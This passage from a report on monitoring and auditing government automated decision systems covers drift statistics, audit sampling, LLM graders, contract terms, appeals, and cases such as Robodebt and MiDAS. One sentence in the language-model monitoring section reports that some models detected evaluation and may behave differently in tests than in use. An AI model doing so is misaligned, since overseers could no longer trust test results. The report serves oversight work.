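| Pensioners | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.14 |

Falls and rises in a group's share both add to the index, so it is zero only if no share has changed. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a value below 0.1 is unremarkable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and a higher one indicates a major shift. These limits are conventions, and the index does not measure harm. If the model is wrong for 1 percent of employees and pensioners and 6 percent of self-employed people, the new mix raises its overall error rate from 2 to 2.75 percent, although the error rate within each group is unchanged. If the model is equally accurate for all three groups, the same shift, with its index of 0.14, leaves the overall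 error rate unchanged.

Chance can also raise the index when there are few cases. With ten categories and 100 new claims, it would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed. The index cannot be calculated when a category is empty, because the logarithm is then undefined. An index for one characteristic at a time can also miss a change in how characteristics combine. For example, the number of self-employed applicants and the number with foreign pensions could both stay the same while far more self-employed applicants had foreign pensions.

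Simpler checks often find the worst faults sooner. Staff can count blank fields, impossible dates and incoming records every day. Checking the dates of the travel records could have alerted HMRC that the Home Office had searched five years of journeys instead of one.

### Auditing a random sample

To detect concept drift, an agency needs true answers, and the surest source is an audit sample. Suppose auditors draw 400 decided cases at random, examine each without seeing the system's output, and find 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, but another 400 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the sample:

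(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 12 errors in 400 cases, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 percent. In a programme with 100,000 claims, that means between 1,700 and 5,200 wrong decisions. If the agency had promised to keep errors below 2 percent, it could not tell from this audit whether it had kept the promise. A sample of 1,600 cases with the same error rate would narrow the interval to between 2.3 and 4.0 percent.

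At 45 minutes per case, an audit of 400 cases takes 300 hours, or $12,000 at $40 an hour. Repeating it every month would take the full casework time of 2.4 reviewers. An agency should include that cost when it calculates what a system will save.

The sample must include unflagged cases to measure misses, which are expensive to find. In the earlier benefit example, the model did not flag 93,500 claims, of which 400 were wrong. Auditors would have to examine about 234 of these unflagged claims, at a cost of about $7,000, to find one wrong claim. Recovering a single overpayment would rarely justify that cost, but the audits also let the agency estimate how many wrong claims the model misses. The agency cannot get this estimate from its investigations because their outcomes are selective labels.

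An agency can sample flagged and unflagged claims at different rates if it weights the results correctly. Suppose auditors examine 400 flagged claims and find 98 wrong, then examine 1,600 unflagged claims and find seven wrong. Each unflagged claim in the sample represents about 58 in the caseload, so the model has missed about 410 wrong claims, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 200 to 840. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would put the share of wrong claims at 5 percent, when the true share is 2 percent. Auditors can review fewer claims if they sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, as long as they still draw some cases from everywhere else.

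### Telling a real change from chance

If an audit finds 12 errors in one month and 17 in the next, the system may not have changed at all. Factories have used control charts for about a century to decide when such a difference deserves attention. Staff first calculate the average from a period when the process was working acceptably. They then draw an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the average, and investigate any result outside them. For an error rate *p* in samples of *n* cases, the limits are

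*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With an average error rate of 3 percent and 400 cases a month, the limits are about 0.4 and 5.6 percent. Seventeen errors in a month, or 4.25 percent, would not trigger an alert, but 23 would. One error or none would also trigger an alert, since it might mean either a real improvement or that the auditors had become careless.

The distance between the limits determines how many false alarms staff receive. If a measure follows a bell curve, it will fall more than two standard deviations from its average by chance about 4.6 percent of the time, and more than three about 0.27 percent of the time. An agency that tracks 20 independent measures every day would get almost one false alarm a day with limits at two standard deviations, and one every 18 or 19 days with limits at three. Staff who get a false alarm every day will soon stop investigating, much like reviewers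 who find that most of the flags they receive are wrong.

Wide limits delay the detection of real changes. If the true error rate doubled to 6 percent, the monthly audit would have about a 60 percent chance of crossing the upper limit in the first month. If the rate rose to 4.5 percent, the chance would be only about one in seven each month, and the higher rate could continue for half a year or more before anyone received an alert. A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess over the average from month to month.

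The reference period should stay fixed until someone decides to replace it. If software recalculates the average from recent months, a slow decline never triggers an alert, because each bad month becomes part of the standard for the next.

### A monitoring cycle

Monitoring starts with a log that lets staff reconstruct each case. For every decision, it should record the model version and settings, the input values at the time, any documents the software retrieved, the output, and the cut-off in force. It should also show who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took, what they decided and why. Later appeals and outcomes should be recorded under the same case number so that staff can connect them to the decision.

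GAO advises agencies to monitor more often where a wrong output would do more harm. The schedule below would suit a system that flags benefit claims. Its intervals and deadlines are illustrative.

| How often | What staff measure | Who receives an alert | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Blank or impossible values, number of cases, share flagged | Technical lead | Find the cause that day and send affected cases to caseworkers |
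| Monthly | Stability index, audit sample, overrides, review time, complaints | Programme manager | Explain the change in writing within ten days, and enlarge the audit or restrict the system if the cause is unclear |
| Yearly | Errors in small groups, delayed outcomes, comparison with staff working alone | Official who accepted the risk at launch | Decide whether to keep, retrain, narrow or stop the system |

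Events such as a new law, a redesigned form, a new source of data or a supplier's update should trigger a test even if none is scheduled. Each alert needs a named recipient with the authority to act on it, because no one in particular has to respond to a warning sent to a shared mailbox.

Measuring errors by group requires more cases than one monthly audit supplies. If a group makes up 5 percent of claimants, a monthly sample of 400 includes only about 20 of them. Over a year, the audits would cover about 240, and seven errors among them would give an interval of 1.4 to 5.9 percent for the group's error rate. An agency that cannot wait a year can audit extra cases from that group.

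*Overrides and review time* are most informative when read with the audit results. If overrides and audited errors both fall, the system has probably improved. If overrides fall but audited errors rise, and the typical review shrinks from 12 minutes to three, reviewers have probably stopped checking.

*Complaints* arrive quickly and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one practitioner warns that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some people may not know they can report a problem. A sudden cluster of complaints from one office or about one form still deserves an immediate look, even if the total is small.

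*Delayed outcomes* can mislead anyone who compares new cases with old ones. For example, the first child benefit enquiries that HMRC closed suggested a far lower share of ineligible claimants than the later results did. Staff should group cases by month of decision and compare them at the same age, such as six months after each decision.

### Monitoring language models

A language model that summarises files or answers questions produces no score to track over time, and two differently worded answers can both be right. Agencies therefore need a fixed test set of typical and difficult requests, with notes on what a correct answer must contain. Staff run it on a schedule and after every update. They should first run it several times on an unchanged model, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If 5 percent of answers normally change between runs, a 6 percent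 change after an update is little evidence that the update had an effect.

Running the old and new models on the same cases is much more informative than testing each on its own sample. Suppose that in 400 cases the new model gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 5 of the old one's errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. With separate samples, a similar gap in error rates could easily be due to chance.

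A test set becomes less useful over time. New rules make its answers out of date, and developers may tune their product to questions they have seen. OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors are not relying directly on the test data, which is easier if the agency keeps part of the set secret. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

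For that reason, people also have to read a random sample of live outputs alongside the original documents. They should look for omissions as well as false statements. Even if they find no serious error, a small sample can rule out only high error rates, because of the 3/*n* limit. Live files contain personal information, so the agency must decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

Reading is slow, so many developers use a second language model as a grader. It can examine every output, but its marks need correction. Suppose a grader detects 80 percent of bad summaries and wrongly fails 5 percent of good ones. If 3 percent of 10,000 summaries are bad, it correctly fails 240 and wrongly fails 485, which makes the failure rate look like 7.25 percent. If *s* is the share of bad outputs that the grader detects and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly fails, then

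true failure rate = (measured failure rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) gives the correct 3 percent. The agency can learn *s* and *f* only by having people grade a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed and of those that it failed. It has to do this again whenever the grader changes. If an update raised *f* from 5 to 7 percent and nobody noticed, the formula would give a failure rate of about 5.6 percent, and staff would look for a fault in the system rather than the grader. A grader built on the same model as the system may also make the same mistakes.

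### What official guidance leaves open

GAO tells agencies to plan their monitoring, decide in advance how much drift is acceptable, and record each problem, its correction and the correction's effect. They should also regularly reassess whether the system is still useful, particularly before expanding it. Setting limits in advance is valuable because officials who already depend on a system will be tempted to excuse a bad result. But GAO gives no numerical limits or schedule, and it would be hard to set ones that suit systems as different as a chatbot and a fraud model.

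OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact uses in a way that can detect changes to the system, its data or the context of its use. Where feasible, this monitoring must include testing and periodic human review. Agencies must also plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency often cannot tell whether a change meets that definition until it has tested the new version. Running a fixed test set after every change lets the agency see whether a fuller assessment is necessary.

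NIST's work explains why agencies struggle with these duties. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 that included experts from more than ten federal agencies. They identify six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Participants lacked trusted standards for any of these. They also had trouble detecting drift. The correct answers they needed to check a system's outputs were often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs were scattered across different systems, and vendors released new features faster than agencies could work out how to monitor them.

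Participants also disagreed or were unsure about basic questions, such as how often to monitor, who should do it, and when an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to need it. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring means literally continuous. Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what participants said and did not test any monitoring method, so their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but not of what works. It also focuses on generative AI. For conventional risk scores, agencies can already use audit samples and control charts, and the main obstacles are cost and attention.

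Some agencies lack the people who would receive an alert. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, completed an AI strategy or adopted a policy on generative AI, according to FedScoop. The agency had published its first list of AI uses that March, two months late. In July it announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir, whose fraud-detection pilot was missing from the list. An agency without a complete list of its systems cannot check that someone is monitoring each of them. The inspector general did not report that the fraud-detection model had failed. The agency accepted all six recommendations, which remain open until it provides evidence that it has carried them out.

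### What a supplier must reveal

An agency can run its own audits on a purchased system, but it depends on the contract to learn what the supplier has changed. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, issued a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and officials may add it to existing ones (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*; Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

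The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides conflicting terms of service. An agency that buys a conventional fraud-scoring or face recognition system would still have to negotiate its own terms, although such systems can do more harm than an office chatbot.

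Under the clause described in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a technology blog post (Zava, 2026), a contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model less accurate, more biased or less constrained by its safeguards. The notice must explain the change and how the contractor evaluated it. Zava notes that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may come long after the change took effect. A contractor that does not look for a decline will have nothing to report. If the agency runs its own test set every week, it may find a decline before the contractor does.

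Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Fifteen days include about 11 working days. To work through 400 test cases from scratch in that time, at 45 minutes each, the agency would need five people doing nothing else. If it already had a test set with known answers and the new model changed one answer in ten, reviewers would have to examine only the 40 changed answers, which would take 30 hours.

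Many companies build their products on another developer's model, so a contractor may not control when that model is retired. When the developer retires it, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement. Zava gives an example of the notice developers provide. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down the same day, so a team that tested its models with those tools might have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

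GSA also reserves the government's right to run automated tests and to suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor must make best efforts to let the agency test the product as its employees use it. This matters because a supplier may add instructions, filters or a document search that change the underlying model's answers. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this term could mean very different things to different people. An agency could therefore use the same power to look for errors or to put political pressure on a vendor.

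For AI agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded intermediate steps, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The contractor only has to supply what the system records, so an agency should ask for a sample log before it signs. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary can help staff find out which file an agent opened before it changed a payment, but not why it opened that file.

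Guidance that the National Archives issued in August 2026 tells agencies to keep AI material as a federal record if they rely on it to make decisions, use it for official business, circulate it or add it to an agency system. They do not have to keep unused query results or commercial software that they have not significantly modified (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*).

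Those exceptions make sense for an archive but can weaken monitoring. A summary that a reviewer rejects as wrong may count as an unused result, but it is evidence of how often the system fails. Nobody can rerun a case once the supplier has retired the model that produced the output, so the agency needs to save the prompt, source documents and model version with each output, including outputs that reviewers reject. When a contract ends, GSA requires the contractor to delete government data permanently unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The agency should copy the logs it needs before the contract ends.

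## Appeals, correction and shutting a system down

An appeal can reveal an error that the agency did not suspect and so did not monitor for, because the person affected often knows something that the agency's records omit. People have a right to have such errors corrected. Appeals also help the agency, because a successful one is usually evidence of a specific fault that may have harmed other people who never complained.

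### From one appeal to everyone affected

The process starts with a notice that reaches the person, ideally before the agency stops a payment. The notice has to give reasons the person can check. With a payslip, someone can easily answer "we assumed that you earned $1,000 in the fortnight ending March 14", but not the vaguer "your income does not match our records". The person also needs to see the data behind the decision, since they may be the only one who can tell that a record belongs to someone else.

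An official who did not make the original decision should then decide the case afresh. A reviewer who only confirms that colleagues followed the procedure will uphold a decision based on a false record. Debt collection should generally wait until the case is decided. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that the benefits agency not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. It also recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the underlying rules.

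If an appeal succeeds, staff have to correct the record as well as the decision, or the next automated check may repeat the mistake. They also have to find out what went wrong and search for other cases with the same fault. If the software misread one employer's payslips, for example, the agency should re-examine every decision based on that employer's payslips. Searching for these other cases does the most good, but it is easy to skip because the person who appealed is already satisfied.

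### Why appeal figures mislead

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 denials, people appeal 100 of them, and 80 of those appeals succeed. If every denial that nobody appealed was right, only 80 were wrong, or 0.8 percent. If every one of them was wrong, the total is 9,980, or 99.8 percent. With *D* denials, *A* appeals and *O* successful appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

*O* / *D* and (*D* − *A* + *O*) / *D*.

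The 80 percent success rate equals the true error rate only if people who were wrongly denied are as likely to appeal as people who were correctly denied. The table assumes that the appeal body always decides correctly and shows what the same 100 appeals would imply under other assumptions.

| Compared with people rightly denied, people wrongly denied are | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---:|
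| Half as likely to appeal | 89% |
| Equally likely to appeal | 80% |
| 10 times as likely to appeal | 29% |
| 50 times as likely to appeal | 7% |

Appeal figures can leave doubt about how many decisions were wrong. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the traditional public health insurance for older people. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility made to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and 95 percent of those appeals succeeded.

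By the formula, anywhere from 17 to 99 percent of the denials could have been wrong, so it doesn't follow that 95 percent were. The inspector general concluded only that insurers had denied some patients necessary care, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed. The 17 percent minimum holds only if every successful appeal corrected a mistake, but some may have succeeded because the doctor sent a document that was missing from the first request.

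Success rates also vary by service. In a companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the same insurers overturned 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. People may have appealed different kinds of cases, or the insurers may have reviewed the appeals more strictly, so the figure does not show that the initial decisions were better.

Most people do not appeal. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, people appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials across all services in 2024, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. In traditional Medicare, the share was 6.4 percent in 2022. Some people never see the notice, some assume the computer is right, and some no longer have the documents they need. A patient about to leave hospital needs a bed elsewhere within days and may accept whatever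 is available. Someone accused of fraud may fear that appealing will make matters worse.

Illness, poor literacy and unstable housing make it harder to appeal. They can also make a wrong decision more likely, for example when someone cannot answer a letter in time. Appeal figures may therefore leave out the people for whom the system is least accurate.

An agency can narrow the range by auditing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If auditors examine 200 of the 9,900 in the example and find 40 wrong, the agency can estimate that about 2,060 of all 10,000 denials were wrong, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 16 to 27 percent. Further appeals would not provide this estimate, because people choose whether to appeal and so are not a random sample.

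### Robodebt: successful appeals that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid income support because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it equally among the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

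Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation spreads the annual total of $26,000 evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000. This is simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Anyone who compared the result with the payslips would have seen the mistake, but the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes for income from as long ago as 2010–11.

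In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

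Public criticism grew during 2016, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the scheme to fix problems with its introduction. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The commission found that this official and one other had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute them. It cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

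Meanwhile, people were winning appeals. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Human Services did not appeal against tribunal member Terry Carney's 2017 rulings or similar later ones, but it kept using averaging. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each ruling, the department cancelled one person's debt but kept the tribunal's reasoning from others with the same kind of debt.

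The department stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser found in September that aspects of the method were unlawful. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A settlement with victims came to $1.2 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing significant first-tier rulings on social security and telling senior officials about them. It also recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. These changes would make a similar failure harder to hide, but someone would still have to recognise that a ruling in one person's case applies to thousands of others.

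### Michigan: fraud findings by default

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment claims in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly across three months, much as Robodebt spread them across a year. When the figures differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest.

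These findings came from rules written by programmers, not from machine learning. The rules treated a discrepancy and a missed deadline as proof of intent, though neither can establish it. An official who read the file could have seen that an employer had reported earnings quarterly, or that the claimant had stopped receiving benefits long before the questionnaire arrived. The system sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30 days for an ordinary appeal had passed.

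Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the state stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It later re-examined its earlier findings and published the results in 2017.

| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Fraud findings that involved a person had a much lower error rate, but more than two in five were still wrong. The difference cannot all be credited to the reviewers, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and claimants who had answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to have a person look at their case. Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

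Michigan's appeal process failed at the first step because people who had not seen a notice could not contest it. As a result, few appeals reached a judge relative to the number of wrong findings, and the agency learned its error rate only by reviewing past cases. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Litigation over the system has left the state liable for $75 million, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025).

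### The Netherlands: appeals that people lost

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. The tax administration's benefits office paid parents in advance and settled the amount after the year ended. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past cases, to give applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether nationality had contributed.

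The worst financial harm came from a legal rule that people applied. The office read the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. A gap of a few hundred euros could produce a debt of tens of thousands, and an official handling such a file could see both amounts. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies rather than through the model.

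In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the benefits office wrote that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but its leaders did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the same parents that August. Parents also went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Anyone who judged the benefits office by its record in that court would have concluded that its decisions were sound.

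A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Within days the government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Better oversight of the model could have ended the discrimination by nationality, but it would not have helped parents whom the office selected in some other way and who then faced the same rule.

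### WISeR: paying reviewers for denials

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a trial in six American states, shows how payment can affect both a review and the appeals that follow. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. Since January 2026, doctors in these states have had to seek approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, or face a review before Medicare pays the claim. Six private companies assess the requests and may use AI to do so. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031.

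The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every denial. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of what Medicare saves when the company denies a request that does not meet the coverage rules. It loses that payment if the denial is overturned on appeal or if it approves the request on resubmission. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for every extra review, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS can also audit the companies, withhold payments or remove a company from the trial.

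These safeguards are weaker than they sound if few people appeal. If patients and doctors appeal 6.4 percent of a company's denials, the traditional Medicare rate in 2022, and win four in five of those appeals, the company loses about 5 percent of its payments. A poor quality score costs it another 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing CMS. With both reductions at their largest, the company would still keep about 85 percent of its payments, before counting denials it reversed on resubmission. By contrast, Medicare covers the review costs of its usual regional contractors, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, so they do not earn more by denying.

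Appealing is also unusually difficult. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a provider whose request is denied can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, so it has to risk not being paid. If it won't take that risk, the patient goes without the treatment and no appeal appears in the statistics.

EFF reports that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. This suggests that the physicians there approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first, rather than merely confirming the first result. The remaining 16 percent is above Medicare Advantage's denial rate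 of under 8 percent, but below the 22.9 percent that KFF gives for the few services that already needed approval in traditional Medicare in 2024. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so none of these rates can be used to tell how many denials were wrong.

The evidence of delay is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within three. A hospital system in Washington State reported that standard approvals took 15 to 20 days instead of three, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denial, according to Hanson. It told the Arizona company, Zyter, that providers and patients had received no decision letters. Zyter replied that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.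 But patients who receive no letter may not know there is a decision to appeal.

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But in a feedback survey among the EFF records, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress said CMS had released no comprehensive data, and asked for the rates of appeal and reversal and the date of the first public audit. Only an audit that includes denials nobody appealed could show whether the trial is cutting waste or necessary treatment. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary law that funds the trial expires on December 11, 2026.

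### Stopping safely

US agencies must discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, but this duty is of little use if nobody has worked out when and how to shut a system down. An agency should set the triggers for a shutdown before launch, while its staff have less reason to defend the system. Some triggers can be numerical, such as an audited rate of wrongful refusals above 2 percent. Others should be events, such as a ruling that the method is unlawful or several successful appeals with the same cause.

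Successful appeals that point to a fault should count even if there are few of them. If one in 100 people affected by a fault appeals, ten successful appeals imply about 1,000 people affected. An agency that waits for 100 such appeals has probably let the fault affect about 10,000 people. A single tribunal ruling against income averaging should have led Australian officials to get a definitive legal opinion and to stop issuing new debts until they had it.

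A named official must be able to pause the system without permission from the managers whose savings targets depend on it, and should set the conditions for restarting. During the 2017 pause in Robodebt, officials dealt with people's experience of the scheme but left the income averaging in place, so the main fault remained when the scheme resumed. Before a restart, staff should show that they have corrected the fault that triggered the pause, and someone outside the programme should check their evidence.

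The harm from shutting down a system depends on what the system does. Robodebt and the fraud findings in Michigan took money from people. Pausing them would have delayed the recovery of genuine debts, but the governments could still have collected those later. Switching off a system that approves benefits or medical treatment may leave people without food or care.

An agency can often stop the harmful part of a system and keep the rest running. Suppose software approves 8,000 claims a month and refuses 2,000, and an audit finds that too many of the refusals are wrong. If staff can decide 2,500 claims a month by hand, shutting the software down completely would leave 7,500 more people waiting every month. If the agency stops only the automatic refusals, staff can decide all 2,000 of those claims without creating a backlog. At 30 minutes a case, this would take about eight reviewers. The software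 would still approve some claims wrongly in the meantime, but that usually does less harm than wrongly refusing them.

WISeR includes an accidental example of such a fallback. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not fully functional or tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to EFF. Medicare would have paid for some unnecessary procedures under that plan, but an untested system would not have refused patients treatment. The plan did not prevent long delays, because the company's online portal was still not working in February. A fallback has to cover the whole decision process, including the forms, letters and telephone line.

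*Manual work* also requires staff who still know how to do it. Staff who have only ever approved a machine's output may be slow and inaccurate when they work without the machine, and an agency that discovers this during a shutdown has no good options. The agency can keep staff in practice by having them decide a random share of ordinary cases by hand, and it can use those decisions as a comparison when judging the system. If a service cannot wait, the agency should rehearse a shutdown before launch and measure how long the queue becomes.

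Agencies should repay people without requiring them to apply, since those who did not appeal are unlikely to apply either. After Robodebt, the Australian government cancelled the debts based on income averaging and committed to repaying what it had collected on them. An agency can do this only if it has logged which decisions used the faulty method. Repayment does not cover other losses, such as interest on a loan taken out to pay a false debt, so people should be able to claim for those as well.

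### Oversight for the whole life of a system

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, want oversight of public benefits systems to begin before an agency decides to build one and to continue until it retires the system. Agencies should first ask whether an algorithm suits the task. If it does, people should take part in individual decisions, and the people the system affects, especially current recipients, should have a say in its adoption, design, use and oversight. Agencies should also choose a form of oversight that fits the task, pay for enough staff, train reviewers, and build tools that give them the right information in time. Whoever oversees a system should have the power to change, suspend or end it.

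The proposal includes software that only applies fixed rules. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that such software causes many of the same problems as machine learning, including faults that are hard to trace and harm on a larger scale than a single official could cause. Robodebt and MiDAS support including it. The American high-impact category leaves out rule-based software, so it would have missed the averaging in Robodebt and probably MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan.

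Consulting recipients would probably have exposed Robodebt's central fault early, because anyone with casual work could have explained that their income changed from fortnight to fortnight. But lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, since some officials concealed the legal doubts and the department carried on despite knowing about the tribunal rulings. Wider participation in the department's own process would not have forced it to stop.

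Requiring human involvement in each decision would have ended the fully automated findings in Michigan. The other parts of the proposal matter too, because a reviewer who applies the same rule to the same discrepancy will often repeat the error. Even among cases with some human involvement, the error rate was 44 percent. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that they don't know what training works or which form of oversight suits benefits programs. They are less careful when they cite Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, because Green mostly argues the opposite in the article.

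The Dutch case is the hardest for the proposal. Officials already examined the applications the model selected, and parents could go to court. Involving parents from the start might have revealed how harsh the all-or-nothing rule was, but the benefits office believed the law required the rule, and for years the highest court agreed. Changing it was up to judges or legislators, and an agency's oversight plan does not bind them.

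All three cases suggest adding an outside body that can obtain the agency's records and publish its own findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Such a body would need to see legal advice and appeal rulings as well as the software, because the clearest early warnings in Australia and the Netherlands were in legal documents.

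## Decisions in which people may die

When an AI system recommends a treatment, directs an ambulance or proposes a military target, a mistake can kill someone before anyone notices it. Appeals, corrections and repayments cannot help that person, so most oversight has to happen before the system acts.

Testing is also harder. Even 30,000 cases without a serious error show only that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 go wrong, and few lethal uses produce that many independent cases under similar conditions. Counting near misses can help. Suppose one faulty medical summary in 50 leads to serious harm, and auditors find 30 faulty summaries among 1,000. The agency should expect about 0.6 cases of serious harm per 1,000 summaries. If it counted only cases of serious harm, it would have about a 55 percent chance of seeing none in the first 1,000 summaries and might wrongly conclude that the system was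 safe. The ratio of 1 in 50 is also uncertain, but faulty summaries are common enough to count.

People can also die because checking takes too long. In M-25-21, OMB requires high-impact AI to have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where practicable, and acknowledges that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before a person could approve the action. The agency using the AI must still oversee the mechanism, in practice by testing it, limiting when it can act and reviewing each activation afterwards.

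### When a check saves more than it costs

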